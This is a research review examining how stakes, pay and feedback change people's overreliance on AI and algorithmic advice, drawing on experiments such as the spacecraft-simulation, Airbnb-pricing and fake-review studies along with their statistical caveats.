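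With AI advice, the high-stakes group took 0.44 standard deviations longer over each decision but was no more accurate. It also overrelied on the AI more, with a small-to-medium effect (r = 0.27). Both groups gave the AI a median trust score of 3.38 out of 5.

The higher overreliance is surprising given how the bonuses worked. Someone who followed every recommendation would have been right 70% of the time, enough to earn part of the low-stakes bonus. The high-stakes bonus, however, fell to zero at 75% accuracy, so the high-stakes group had more reason to be selective about the AI's advice.

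The results are less clear on measures that account for people's first answers. The median RSR, the share of cases in which people kept a right answer against wrong advice, was 0.33 with high stakes and 0.42 with low stakes (p = 0.054). The median RAIR, the share in which they switched from a wrong answer to the AI's right one, was 0.67 with high stakes and 0.61 with low stakes, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.51).

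With so few people, even the significant results are fragile. An effect of r = 0.27 among 52 people corresponds to a p-value of about 0.05, so the result for overreliance is barely stronger than the one for RSR. Johnson reports the difference in time, 0.44 standard deviations, as significant, but in groups of this size it would normally give a two-sided p-value of about 0.12.

It is also unclear whether the high-stakes group felt that more was at stake, since both groups gave the diagnosis the same top rating for importance. Most of the low-stakes group may already have cared as much as the scale could measure. The bonus also depended on accuracy over the whole session, so no single decision carried high stakes.

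Johnson also examined whether people who took longer over a decision were more likely to resist wrong advice. With low stakes, when people took one standard deviation longer, their odds of keeping their right answer were about three times as high. Johnson interprets the high-stakes result as people deferring more to wrong advice the longer they deliberated. But multiplying the low-stakes odds ratio (3.09) by the change under high stakes (0.32) gives about 1, so with high stakes the odds hardly varied with time. These results are correlations, and people may take longer over harder images.

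The experiment is therefore weak evidence that higher stakes increase overreliance. It is somewhat better evidence against the prediction that higher stakes substantially reduce overreliance, because overreliance was higher when the stakes were higher.

### Why extra effort might not catch errors

Johnson suggests that the creatures were hard to diagnose, so participants doubted their own judgment and, under pressure, deferred to the AI. The experiment didn't test this explanation. The Nairobi results offer little support for it, since a much larger bonus left students about as confident as before. However, those students had no adviser to defer to.

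Later experiments with AI advice have had mixed results. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that paying people for right answers made them more confident when they had no AI advice, but not when advice was available. This fits the idea that an adviser undermines people's confidence in themselves. But the payment also led people to ask for advice less often and to give more right answers when advice was available. If higher stakes only made people spend more time, accuracy should not have improved.

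Another possible explanation is social loafing, in which people put less effort into a shared task because they feel less responsible for it. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, looked for this among 42 students who inspected pictures of circuit boards for defects. Half of the students worked alone. The others believed that a robot had inspected the boards first, and saw its marks around the defects. The pictures were blurred except inside a small square that students moved with the mouse, so the researchers could record how much of each board the students uncovered.

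The robot marked every defect in the first 240 pictures and missed 5 defects in the last 80. Students working with the robot found an average of 3.3 of those 5, while students working alone found 4.2. Yet the two groups uncovered about as much of each board, spent about as long on it, and gave similar ratings of their effort and of how responsible they felt.

These ratings make shared responsibility a doubtful explanation. Cymek and colleagues think it more likely that students working with the robot kept moving the square but paid less attention to what it revealed. The students had seen the robot find 72 defects in a row, so they had little reason to expect a miss. But if they had decided that checking wasn't worth the effort, they should have spent less time on it, and they didn't. The experiment was small, and the difference appears to be significant only on a one-sided test.

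*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) gives the clearest evidence that people can look at the right information without taking it in. The researchers trained engineering students to run the life-support system of a simulated spacecraft. When something broke, an automated aid displayed a diagnosis, which students could check by clicking on gauges and graphs that each stayed visible for ten seconds. The researchers told them that the aid was reliable but not perfect and that they should check its diagnosis before ordering a repair.

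In the first experiment, the aid eventually gave a wrong diagnosis, and 18 of the 42 students who had an aid followed it. Of the 14 students who worked without one, 13 identified the same fault correctly, so the readings contained enough information to find it. Eleven of the 18 had opened all the readings needed to tell that the aid was wrong. Students who caught the error slowed down when the readings contradicted the aid, while those who missed it spent no longer on each reading than when the aid was right.

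In the second experiment, the researchers stopped the simulation as soon as each student had accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis, and asked what the readings had shown. Of 88 students, 11 accepted the diagnosis. Six of the 11 hadn't opened all the readings they needed. The other five had, but four of them couldn't correctly report the readings. Three of those four remembered the nitrogen flow as normal, which would have fitted the aid's diagnosis, but it had been far below normal. Only one student knew that the readings contradicted the aid and followed it anyway. Among the 77 who rejected the diagnosis, just four couldn't recall everything they had checked.

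These are small numbers, but other studies have found the same pattern. In *Misuse of automation*, an earlier report on the same 88 students, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey write that in previous studies up to half of those who followed wrong advice had looked up everything they needed to check it. Manzey and colleagues also cite an eye-tracking study in which pilots looked at the display showing their autopilot's mode and still got the mode wrong.

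Sometimes people can check an AI's answer without looking anything up. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, participants classified samples made up of dark and light cells. On the samples that the AI got wrong, people working alone made errors 4% of the time, so most participants could have answered correctly from the picture. But people with the AI's advice made errors 35% of the time, and 32% if they had read a warning that the AI could be wrong.

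Expertise reduces such errors but doesn't prevent them. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which even very experienced radiologists rated far fewer mammograms correctly when a supposed AI gave a wrong suggestion. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reports that both novices and experts monitor automation poorly when other tasks compete for their attention, and that simple practice doesn't solve the problem.

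If people miss errors for different reasons, no single remedy will help them all. Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009) make this point about "over-reliance", a term that covers several kinds of mistake that training or new procedures may not address. A reminder to check might help someone who never opened the readings, but it would do little for someone who opened them all and remembered the nitrogen flow as normal. Lyell and colleagues note that measures to reduce automation bias, including prompts to verify, had had little success by 2017.

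### The cost-benefit reply

Much of this evidence fits the view that people weigh effort against losses. On that view, a check is worth making when p × d × L > c, where d is the chance that the check catches and corrects an error. If the person can't recognise the error, d is close to zero and the check is worth almost nothing, however large the loss L. People should then catch few extra errors when the stakes rise. Higher stakes should help more when errors are easy to see, as they did in the maze experiment and on the bat-and-ball question.

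The rule can also explain why people spend longer for so little benefit. In the Nairobi experiment, only one of each student's two bonus questions counted, so a right answer was worth an average of $65 with the high bonus and 65 cents with the normal one. If an extra minute raised the chance of a right answer by one percentage point, it was worth 65 cents and 0.65 cents respectively. The median student's income was about $120 a month, or roughly 1.25 cents a minute for someone working 160 hours. On these figures, the extra minute was well worth spending for the high bonus but not for the normal one. People can therefore respond sensibly to higher stakes and still get most answers wrong.

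The two views differ more over errors that people could catch but don't. In the spacecraft simulation, d could have been high, because almost everyone without an aid found the fault. Students who opened the right readings needed only a few more seconds to compare them with the diagnosis. Higher stakes may not change inattention if it is a habit that people don't notice in themselves, but a larger loss might make people look properly if they pay less attention because they expect the aid to be right.

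The spacecraft experiments can't test this view, because every student received €70 regardless of performance. But in the second experiment, 9 of the 44 students who had never seen the aid fail accepted the wrong diagnosis, compared with 2 of the 44 who had seen it fail once. This fits the cost-benefit rule, in which people have more reason to check when they think errors are likely. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) also supports that rule. It attributes overreliance to the way experiments usually reward people, and reports that "dynamic" incentives reduced it, while fixed ones encouraged participants to game the system.

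An experimenter could test between the views by varying the stakes, giving everyone the same evidence of an error, and then asking them what they had seen. If people with more at stake opened the same readings but remembered them more accurately, that would show that higher stakes improve attention as well as increasing the time people spend checking.

The reply doesn't explain why Johnson found more overreliance with higher stakes. If participants simply couldn't detect the AI's errors, they should have accepted about as many wrong recommendations as they did with lower stakes. If the increase is real, the stakes must also have changed how much weight they gave the AI's judgment compared with their own.

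## The view that stakes change whom people trust

On this view, higher stakes mainly change how much weight people give an AI's answer. People can change this weight without checking whether the answer is right.

The tenant might accept the chatbot's reading of the lease when a week's rent is at stake, but follow a friend who once worked for a letting agent when a year's rent is. The tenant is checking the chatbot's answer if they use the friend's opinion to look for a mistake in it. If they follow the friend only because they feel that advice on something so important should come from a person, they have learned nothing about whether the chatbot was right, and the friend may be less reliable than the chatbot.

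The view is compatible with trust shifting in either direction. In some experiments, higher stakes made people turn from an algorithm to a human expert or their own judgment. In others, such as Johnson's, people with more at stake deferred to the machine more.

### From an algorithm to a human expert

Filiz, Judek and colleagues (2023), in *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity*, asked 143 students in Germany to imagine running a business that could use either an algorithm or human experts to provide a service. Each student read about one of six services. Failure could do serious harm in three of them (driving passengers, reading MRI scans and assessing criminal case files). The other three were matching people on a dating site, choosing recipes for meal boxes and forecasting the weather. The researchers told everyone that the algorithm succeeded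 70% of the time and the experts 60%. To determine whether the service succeeded, students drew a card from a pack with those odds, and they earned €4 if it was a winning card.

The algorithm was the better choice in all six cases, but 49.3% of students chose the human experts for the serious services, compared with 29.2% for the others. The researchers had expected the opposite, thinking people would try harder on important decisions and so pay more attention to the success rates. They call the result a "tragedy" because people rejected the better option most often where failure would do the most damage.

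However, the six services differ in more than how much harm they can do. People were used to computers forecasting the weather but not to computers assessing criminal cases. The serious services also raise moral questions that recipes don't. Filiz and colleagues tried to address this by comparing all ten ways of splitting the services into two groups of three. The split by severity produced the largest difference (p = 0.014), followed by the split by how widely algorithms already did the work (p = 0.056).

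This is some evidence that severity mattered, but the ten comparisons overlap. Every other split also partly measures severity, because it puts two of the serious services on one side and one on the other. The split by severity may in turn partly reflect other differences between the services. The students also didn't see the "trivial" services as trivial. On a scale from 0 to 10, they rated the seriousness of choosing recipes at 7.9, not far below assessing criminal case files at 8.7.

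Filiz, Kirchhoff and colleagues (2026) removed this problem in *Algorithm aversion depending on the consequences of a decision* by changing only how severe the consequences were. They asked 150 students to imagine managing a large company that needed outside advice on a complicated decision. The students could use a respected management consultant, who was right 60% of the time, or a computer program that was right 70% of the time. Half read that the decision would barely affect the company's sales and profits. The other half read that a failure would dramatically reduce both and threaten the company's survival.

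| | Chose the consultant, little at stake | Chose the consultant, much at stake |
|---|---|---|
| All 150 students | 17.3% | 30.7% |
| 99 business students | 11.5% | 36.2% |
| 51 other students | 30.4% | 21.4% |

The difference among all the students fell just short of the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.056), and the data are compatible with anything from no effect to an increase of about 27 percentage points. Among business students the difference was larger and clearly significant (p = 0.008). The researchers suggest this may be because those students were more familiar with such decisions.

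The last row of the table, calculated by subtracting the business students from the total, makes the result look less general. The other 51 students chose the consultant slightly less often when the stakes were high, so the whole increase came from the business students. With so few students, the slight decrease could easily be chance. Familiarity might explain the difference between the groups, or it might be an accident of dividing a small sample.

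Every student in the experiment earned €1 if the decision succeeded and nothing if it failed, however much the company stood to lose. Choosing the consultant therefore cost them an average of 10 cents in both versions. The experiment shows how people respond to a description of high stakes when acting on it costs them almost nothing.

### Why the preference costs more as stakes rise

If the success rates are accurate, higher stakes strengthen the case for the algorithm. Let G be what the company gains from a successful decision and L what it loses from a failed one. An adviser who is right with probability s is worth s × G − (1 − s) × L on average. The difference between an adviser who is right 70% of the time and one who is right 60% of the time is therefore

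0.1 × (G + L)

Choosing the consultant costs the company an average of €200 if it stands to gain or lose €1,000, and €1.1 million if it stands to gain €1 million or lose €10 million.

A manager could still have reasons to prefer the consultant. The success rates are averages, and a decision that could ruin the company may not resemble the decisions used to calculate them. A consultant might notice something unusual about the case, or work harder on it because it matters. If things go wrong, the manager may also find it easier to explain following a respected expert than following a program. None of these reasons applied in the experiment, where a random draw used the stated rates regardless of the story. But the researchers had asked students to imagine being managers, and some may have answered as they thought a manager should.

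In both experiments, the students chose an adviser without seeing the advice, so they had nothing to check. If the effect of severity is real, the results are good evidence that stakes can change trust without any checking. They don't show how carefully the students would have read the advice.

### The threat of a loss

A third experiment from the same university put the students' own money at risk. In *Casting out the devil with Beelzebub?*, Bizer, Filiz and colleagues (2024) tested whether loss aversion, the tendency to mind losing a sum more than gaining it pleases, would push the students towards the better adviser.

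First, 200 students worked through 50 rounds of a tedious coding task, which was meant to make them feel they had earned their pay. Half received a €5 note and then faced an investment decision that could lose them €3. They could give the decision to an algorithm with a 30% chance of a loss or a human expert with a 40% chance. The other half received €2 for the same work and could gain €3, with a 70% chance of success from the algorithm and 60% from the expert. In both versions, students ended up with either €2 or €5, with an expected average of €4.10 if they chose the algorithm and €3.80 if they chose the expert.

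The students chose the human expert 23% of the time when they could lose money and 9% of the time when they could gain it (p = 0.007). The researchers had again expected the opposite. Bizer and colleagues cite a review of 150 articles which found that, on average, a loss feels roughly twice as bad as an equal gain feels good. If so, the algorithm's advantage should have felt about twice as large to the students who could lose money.

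Bizer and colleagues suggest that a possible loss makes the consequences seem more severe, which would make this result consistent with the other two experiments. The wording could also explain the result, because the loss version stated how often each adviser failed, while the gain version stated how often each succeeded. Dietvorst and colleagues found that people forgive an algorithm's mistakes less readily than a human's, so reading that an algorithm fails 30% of the time might put people off it even if they don't feel that more is at stake.

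The three experiments also provide less independent support than they seem to. All took place in one university laboratory, and the last two ran over the same two weeks in 2024, so some students may have taken part in both. Other researchers have had mixed results. Bizer and colleagues cite an experiment by Lin and colleagues in which the difference between gains and losses affected people's trust in recommendations from humans but not from a computer. Filiz and colleagues mention another by Renier, Schmid Mast and Bekbergenova in which the size of the consequences for the person affected made no difference to algorithm aversion. But its participants earned nothing for good decisions and had no clear evidence that the algorithm was better.

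### From one's own judgment to an algorithm

The largest experiment on pay and algorithmic advice found a shift in the other direction. In *Incentives, Framing, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, Greiner, Grünwald and colleagues (2026) asked almost 1,500 people to estimate the nightly price of ten Airbnb apartments in Vienna. About a third worked without advice. The rest made a first estimate, saw an algorithm's estimate, and then gave a final one. Some participants received fixed pay, others earned more for accurate estimates, and others competed in a tournament.

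The usual measure of reliance in this kind of task is the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves from their first estimate towards the advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Someone who first guesses €80, sees an algorithm's estimate of €120 and settles on €100 has moved halfway, so the weight is 0.5. Keeping the first estimate gives a weight of 0, and adopting the algorithm's gives 1.

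Pay for accuracy and a tournament both made Greiner and colleagues' participants spend longer on the task and rely more on the algorithm. Compared with fixed pay, pay for accuracy raised the weight of advice by about 0.14 on the first apartment and 0.09 on the later ones. The tournament had a smaller effect, about 0.06 or 0.07 on the later apartments.

The extra time doesn't seem to explain the extra reliance on the algorithm. Participants paid for accuracy spent about six seconds longer on their initial estimate, before they saw the advice, but less than a second longer on the final one. Among people who received advice, those paid for accuracy took 24 seconds longer than those on fixed pay over the first apartment, but less than 4 seconds longer over each of the last five, a difference that could be chance. They still relied more on the algorithm. A change in whose estimate they trusted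 would explain this pattern better than closer attention to the advice.

Participants seem to have worked harder on their own first estimates and then given them less weight. The extra seconds might still count as a form of checking, because a more careful estimate could help someone notice bad advice. But the incentives didn't make first estimates reliably more accurate for people who received ordinary algorithmic advice.

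Some participants read that the algorithm's estimate also drew on five people who knew the Viennese property market. This description made participants rely on the advice more when their pay was fixed, but made almost no difference when they were paid for accuracy. Having money at stake weakened the appeal of human involvement, whereas the stakes described in the company experiment appear to have strengthened it.

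Filiz and colleagues kept the pay the same in both versions of the company experiment because they thought that people who saw only one version wouldn't notice a difference in pay. Each of Greiner's participants also saw only one pay scheme, but the scheme still affected what they did.

### When relying more is an improvement

Relying more on a machine improves decisions when the machine is better than the person. Suppose someone is right 60% of the time alone, an AI is right 70% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. In 100 decisions, the AI will be right and the person wrong in 28, and the person right and the AI wrong in 18. If the person can't tell these cases apart but becomes 10 percentage points more likely to follow the AI when they disagree, they gain 2.8 right answers and lose 1.8 through greater overreliance, for a net gain of 1.

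If the AI is right only 50% of the time, it instead corrects the person in 20 cases and misleads them in 30, so the same shift leaves them with one fewer right answer in every hundred decisions. A shift in trust helps only if it is towards the more accurate of the two, and people often don't know which that is.

In the Airbnb task, the algorithm's estimates were a much better guide to the real price than the participants' own. Combining the two estimates predicted the price best when the algorithm's had about 16 times the weight of the participant's. People who received advice made far smaller errors than people who didn't, so those who moved further towards the algorithm's estimate were generally right to do so.

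The extra reliance should therefore have made the final estimates more accurate, but the evidence for this is weak. An early summary of the experiment, *Incentives, Framing, and Trust in AI*, reported that incentives improved performance both with and without advice. In the fuller analysis, the improvement in final estimates was mostly not significant, even though greater reliance on the algorithm was associated with smaller errors. The researchers suspect that the benefit was hard to detect because people varied so much in their first estimates and in how far they moved from them.

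### Incentives that drove people away from a formula

Two older experiments found that incentives reduced the use of a helpful aid. In one, *Factors influencing the use of a decision rule in a probabilistic task*, Arkes, Dawes and Christensen gave participants a formula to help them predict which students had won honours. Paid participants tended to abandon the formula and got slightly fewer predictions right than unpaid ones, a difference of about half a prediction per person out of 20.

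Ashton (1990), in *Pressure and Performance in Accounting Decision Settings*, had people predict the credit ratings of company bonds from three measures of financial performance. In one pair of groups, the prospect of a prize raised the average number of correct ratings from 4.6 to 5.6. Camerer and Hogarth report that in another pair it had the same harmful effect as in the honours experiment. They attribute both results to the extra effort that incentives produce. Following a formula takes little effort, so people who want to try harder add their own judgment to it or ignore it, and their predictions often get worse.

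Greiner and colleagues tested this explanation and found the reverse. Their experiment deserves more weight on the effect of pay because it was large and the difference in the honours experiment was so small. But it doesn't show that the older results were wrong, since the tasks differed in several ways that could have affected the results.

The kind of incentive is one of them. In the groups that Ashton's prize helped, it went to the best two of 51 people. If people with a decision aid compete for such a prize, everyone who follows the aid throughout will get the same score, so anyone who wants to win has to depart from it somewhere. Abandoning a good formula can then be a sensible gamble even though it lowers the average score. Competition could also be why the tournament in the Airbnb experiment increased reliance less than pay for accuracy did. It can't explain the honours experiment,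 where each right answer earned the same amount.

### What might reconcile the results

Gomaa, Hunton and Rose (2008), in *The effects of control risk and litigation risk on decision aid reliance*, tested 118 professional auditors and found that they relied more on a decision aid's recommendations when the risk of a lawsuit was high. They also relied on it more when the company's internal controls, its safeguards against accounting errors, were more likely to fail.

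| Experiment | What changed | Alternative to the algorithm | Reliance on the algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filiz and colleagues, six services | Described harm | Human expert | Fell |
| Filiz and colleagues, company decision | Described harm | Human expert | Fell (p = 0.056) |
| Bizer and colleagues | Real money, as a loss or a gain | Human expert | Fell with a possible loss |
| Arkes and colleagues | Pay for right answers | Own judgment | Fell |
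| Ashton | Prize | Own judgment | Fell |
| Greiner and colleagues | Pay for accuracy or rank | Own judgment | Rose |
| Gomaa and colleagues | Risk of a lawsuit or weak controls | Own judgment | Rose |

Perhaps people turn to humans when the stakes are only described and to the more accurate source when real money is at stake. This fits the company and Airbnb experiments but not the others. Bizer's students had real money at risk and moved towards the human expert, and payment moved people away from the formula in the honours experiment. The auditors moved towards the machine even though their risk of being sued was only hypothetical.

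What people could use instead of the algorithm explains more of the results. In all three German experiments, people chose between an algorithm and a human expert, and higher stakes moved them towards the expert. In the Airbnb and auditing experiments, the alternative was their own judgment, and higher stakes moved them towards the algorithm. Only the two older experiments don't fit this pattern. The same person could respond in both ways. When a decision is serious, they may trust themselves less and want help from almost any competent source, but still prefer a human expert to a machine when both are available.

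Participants in the honours experiment may have behaved as they did because they knew that the formula was right 70% of the time, and so would get 6 of the 20 students wrong. Someone eager to earn more might try to spot those six. The Airbnb participants learned what data the algorithm used and which apartment features it considered, which gives less reason to expect a particular number of mistakes. People can also move part of the way towards a price estimate, but they must either follow or reject a yes-or-no prediction.

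The Airbnb experiment gives some evidence against a seemingly simpler explanation, that overconfident people are more likely to abandon a formula when a right answer pays because they think they can beat it. Paying for accuracy increased reliance even among overconfident participants, by about 0.08, compared with 0.15 among the others, so overconfidence may have weakened the effect but didn't reverse it.

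People with more at stake may also choose whatever would be easiest to defend afterwards. For a manager, that might be a respected consultant. For an auditor, it might be the firm's own decision aid, and Gomaa and colleagues warn that legal pressure could produce a "check list" mentality in which auditors put compliance above their own judgment. If so, the direction of the shift in trust would depend on what colleagues, courts or clients consider reasonable, and could change as AI advice becomes more normal. None of these experiments varied how defensible each choice was, so this is a guess.

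## How the size of a reward or penalty changes deference to AI

If people weigh effort against losses, they should defer to an AI less as more money depends on the answer, but each extra dollar should matter less than the one before. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues explain why in *When Thinking Pays Off*. In their model, a person can either accept the AI's answer or solve the problem alone, which takes effort. Let a be the chance that the AI is right, h the chance that the person would be right alone, e the cost of the effort in money, G the reward for a right answer and P the penalty for a wrong one. Accepting earns a × G − (1 − a) × P on average, and solving earns h × G − (1 − h) × P − e. Accepting is at least as good as solving when

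a ≥ h − e / (G + P)

The last term shows how far the AI's accuracy can fall below the person's before the AI is no longer worth following. The table gives this gap for a problem that takes 30 seconds to solve, which is 10 cents' worth of effort at $12 an hour.

| Difference in pay between a right and a wrong answer | How much less accurate the AI can be |
|---|---|
| $0.20 | 50 percentage points |
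| $0.50 | 20 percentage points |
| $1.30 | 8 percentage points |
| $5 | 2 percentage points |
| $50 | 0.2 percentage points |

On these figures, deference should fall steeply over the first dollar or so and then level off. The model assumes that people know how accurate they and the AI are. In practice they often don't, and they don't learn it from being offered a larger reward.

### Pay combined with feedback

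Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, report one of the largest improvements in any paid experiment with AI advice. They study "cognitive surrender", which they define as adopting an AI's answer with little or no scrutiny. In their third experiment, 450 online participants answered seven trick questions like the one about the bat and the ball. On six of them, participants could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly set to give the right answer about half the time and the tempting wrong answer otherwise.

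One group received no bonus or feedback. The other earned $0.20 and an entry in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned after each question whether they had got it right.

| | No bonus or feedback | Bonus and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected the chatbot's wrong answers | 20.0% | 42.3% |
| Rejected the chatbot's right answers | 12.4% | 7.8% |
| Answered correctly when the chatbot was wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |
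| Answered correctly when the chatbot was right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Answered correctly with no chatbot available | 42.4% | 64.2% |

The first two rows cover only the questions on which people consulted the chatbot. The second group rejected more of the chatbot's wrong answers and fewer of its right ones, so both overreliance and underreliance fell. Without a bonus or feedback, people were about 8 percentage points more likely to reject a wrong answer than a right one, compared with 34.5 points with both.

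However, much of the improvement had little to do with the chatbot. Accuracy rose by 22 points on the question that everyone answered without it, compared with 15 points on the questions where it was wrong. People in the second group seem to have become better at trick questions in general, which would also have helped them recognise the chatbot's wrong answers.

There is no sign that a bonus and feedback reduced the harm from wrong chatbot answers. When the chatbot was wrong, people without a bonus or feedback were 12 points less accurate than when they had no chatbot, and people with both were 19 points less accurate. The larger drop could easily be due to chance, because each person answered only one question without the chatbot.

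The experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from money, because no group received only the bonus or only the feedback. The cost-benefit rule gives good reason to expect both to matter, since the value of a check depends on the loss from an error multiplied by the chance of one. The bonus raised the loss, and the feedback would have raised people's estimate of how often the chatbot was wrong. Someone who followed its first two answers had a three-in-four chance of learning that at least one was mistaken.

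Suppose checks catch 80% of errors and people value their time at 20 cents a minute. A $0.20 bonus then justifies about 2.4 seconds of checking for someone who believes the chatbot is wrong 5% of the time, and 24 seconds for someone who has learned that it is wrong half the time. People also learn from feedback that the obvious answer is often wrong, which helps whether or not they use a chatbot.

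The Nairobi experiment suggests that money alone would have had a smaller effect. Raising the bonus there from $1.30 to $130 increased accuracy on similar trick questions by only 10 points. The participants and questions were different, but 20 cents and a lottery entry probably would not have had twice that effect without the feedback.

Shaw and Nave's data could partly separate the effect of the bonus from the effect of the feedback. Nobody had received feedback when they answered their first question, so any difference between the groups on that question must come from the promise of money and feedback. But the main results combine all the questions. A better test would add a group with only the bonus and another with only the feedback.

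### Pay when the advice is almost always wrong

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro tested a small bonus and penalty without feedback in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*. They asked people six questions about minor visual details in films, such as the colour of a turtle in an Italian cartoon. The AI they used got these questions wrong almost every time, though stronger chatbots got many of them right. Participants could always decline to answer.

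In three experiments with about 2,500 people in total, some participants gained $0.10 for a right answer, lost $0.10 for a wrong one and got nothing for "I don't know". The others had no money at stake. In Studies 2 and 3, participants with access to the AI chose whether to ask for its advice. In Study 4, the advice appeared automatically. Each cell in the table gives the result without money at stake, then the result with it.

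| | Study 2 | Study 3 | Study 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests for advice, out of six | 5.44 → 4.93 | 5.27 → 4.53 | Advice always shown |
| Right answers, with AI | 10% → 17% | 11% → 16% | 7% → 14% |
| "I don't know", with AI | 1% → 2% | 2% → 8% | 1% → 7% |
| Right answers, without AI | 28% → 33% | 28% → 27% | 27% → 27% |
| "I don't know", without AI | 17% → 21% | 32% → 41% | 35% → 39% |

Putting ten cents at stake was enough to make people ask for less AI advice and give more right answers. In Study 4, where they couldn't avoid seeing the advice, the money also led them to override it more often. But most of the AI's harm to accuracy remained. In Study 3, access to the AI lowered the share of right answers by 17 percentage points without money at stake and by 11 points with it. In Study 4, the drops were 20 and 13 points.

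These results measure deference and provide little evidence about checking. Participants could compare the advice only with their memory of the film unless they looked elsewhere, and the researchers didn't record whether they did. If the money had led many people to search the web, participants without the AI should also have answered more questions correctly. They did in Study 2, but not in Studies 3 and 4. So most of the improvement probably came from people trusting their own memory or guesses more.

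Because the advice was almost always wrong, the experiments also can't show whether people became better at judging it. Someone who ignored the AI completely would have looked like an excellent judge of its answers. If the AI had usually been right, relying on it less would have led people to give fewer right answers. Shaw and Nave's experiment is more informative on this point because their chatbot was right about half the time.

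In Study 3, paid participants with the AI got an average of 16% of the six questions right and 76% wrong, so they lost an average of 36 cents under the payment rule. Paid participants without the AI lost an average of 3 cents. Anyone could have avoided a loss by answering "I don't know" every time.

People accepted such a bad bet because they misjudged the odds. If q is the chance that an answer is right, it is worth giving when q × G is greater than (1 − q) × P, or

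q > P / (G + P)

When the reward for a right answer equals the penalty for a wrong one, answering is profitable on average only if the chance of being right is above 50%. In Study 2, paid participants with access to the AI got only 17% of the questions right, but they rated their confidence at 73.5 out of 100 on average, so answering looked profitable. Raising both the reward and the penalty to $10 would leave the threshold at 50%. People who trust the AI's answer would therefore have no new reason to say "I don't know", though the higher stakes might make them think harder or feel more afraid of losing.

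Increasing only the penalty would raise how sure people should be before answering. With a $0.10 reward and a $0.30 penalty, they should answer only if they are at least 75% sure. The balance between reward and penalty can therefore matter as much as their size when people are free to decline. If they have to answer, as in Holstein and colleagues' model, only the difference in pay between a right and a wrong answer matters.

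Reminding people about the money may matter too. In Study 2, Marcoccia and colleagues explained the payment once at the start, and the money made no clear difference to how often people with the AI said "I don't know". In Study 3, the amounts were the same but a reminder appeared with every question, and the share of "I don't know" answers rose by 6 points. They also stopped asking people how confident they were, because that question might have encouraged guessing, so the reminder may not explain the whole difference.

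### A penalty on a task that people find very hard

Larger penalties have given less encouraging results. Haduong and Smith asked people to identify fake hotel reviews with help from an AI that was wrong on half of the reviews shown. The first version of their paper, subtitled *Performance Pressure Improves AI-Assisted Decision Making*, reported that people used advice more appropriately when more was at stake. The revised version dropped "improves" from the title and reported mostly worse results under pressure.

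The first version compared 40 workers on fixed pay with 45 who could lose part of a bonus. The second group judged eight reviews with a $1 bonus that fell by $0.10 for each error, and eight with a $2 bonus that fell by $0.80 for each error. With $0.80 at risk, people who were wrong switched to the AI's right answer more often than with fixed pay (a higher RAIR), and people who were right kept their answers against wrong advice about as well (a similar RSR). With $0.10 at risk, RSR was lower than with fixed pay and RAIR was not clearly different.

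These effects were tiny, with correlations of about 0.02. An effect that small among 85 people would not normally be significant, so the tests probably treated each decision as if it came from a different person. People were right 48% of the time with fixed pay and 49% with the bonus, about what they would get by guessing. They spent an average of 69 seconds considering the advice when they had $0.80 at risk and 63 seconds when they had $0.10, but the times varied so much that the difference could be due to chance. Haduong and Smith rejected about three-quarters of submissions, for reasons such as workers failing attention checks or using AI to answer the written questions.

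The two penalties were also less different than they look, especially for the workers who found the task hardest. In the part with the larger penalty, three errors wiped out the whole $2 bonus, and further errors cost nothing. Someone who guessed on all eight reviews had about an 86% chance of losing it all, and getting one more review right was worth an average of about 12 cents to them, compared with 10 cents in the part with the smaller penalty. For someone who could get 70% right, it was worth about 39 cents.

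The revision had 302 participants and a simpler payment scheme. Participants earned $0.50 for each right answer, and some also lost $0.80 for each wrong one. In the regression analysis, more pressure was associated with slightly lower RSR (by 0.043 on a scale from 0 to 1) and slightly lower overall accuracy (by 1.6 percentage points). RAIR was also slightly lower, by 0.022, though this could be chance (p = 0.078).

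The revision deserves more weight because it had more participants and a payment that was easier to understand. Its participants may have choked, meaning that anxiety about the result made them perform worse. Haduong and Smith discussed this possibility in the first version but saw no sign of it there. The revision's results don't look like a shift in trust, because RAIR should have risen as RSR fell if people had simply deferred to the AI more.

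Extra effort also could do little to improve people's answers in this task. They couldn't look up whether a review was genuine, and rereading it helps only someone who knows what a fake looks like. Under the revised payment, someone who is right 60% of the time would lose an average of 2 cents per review, and someone who guesses would lose 15 cents, so the penalty gave people a strong reason to worry about errors they had almost no way to avoid.

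### Paying people to work without the AI

An employer could also keep the total pay the same and change what people earn it for. Holstein and colleagues tested this with 180 people, who had five minutes to classify up to 30 blurred photographs into 16 categories. For each photograph, participants saw the AI's suggestion and how confident it was. They could accept the suggestion or classify the photograph themselves. The researchers picked the photographs so that the AI was wrong on about half.

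Everyone could earn at most £1.80 on top of a fixed £1:

- **Standard pay.** Each right answer earned £0.06, whether or not the participant accepted the AI's suggestion.
- **Fixed bonus.** Each right answer earned £0.03, plus another £0.03 if the participant had chosen to classify the photograph.
- **Targeted bonus.** Each right answer earned £0.03, plus £0.06 if the participant had chosen to classify the photograph and the AI's confidence was below 50%.

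This might work because, in their model, a bonus for solving a problem alone offsets the effort if it equals e / h, the cost of the effort divided by the person's chance of being right. If a problem takes 10 cents' worth of effort and people solve it half the time, the bonus would have to be 20 cents. People would then follow the AI only if it was at least as accurate as they were.

| | Standard pay | Fixed bonus | Targeted bonus |
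|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's suggestion, all photographs | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Accepted it where people usually do better | 22.1% | 15.4% | 13.1% |
| Accepted it where the AI usually does better | 73.4% | 29.7% | 52.3% |
| Right answers, all photographs | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Photographs completed | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

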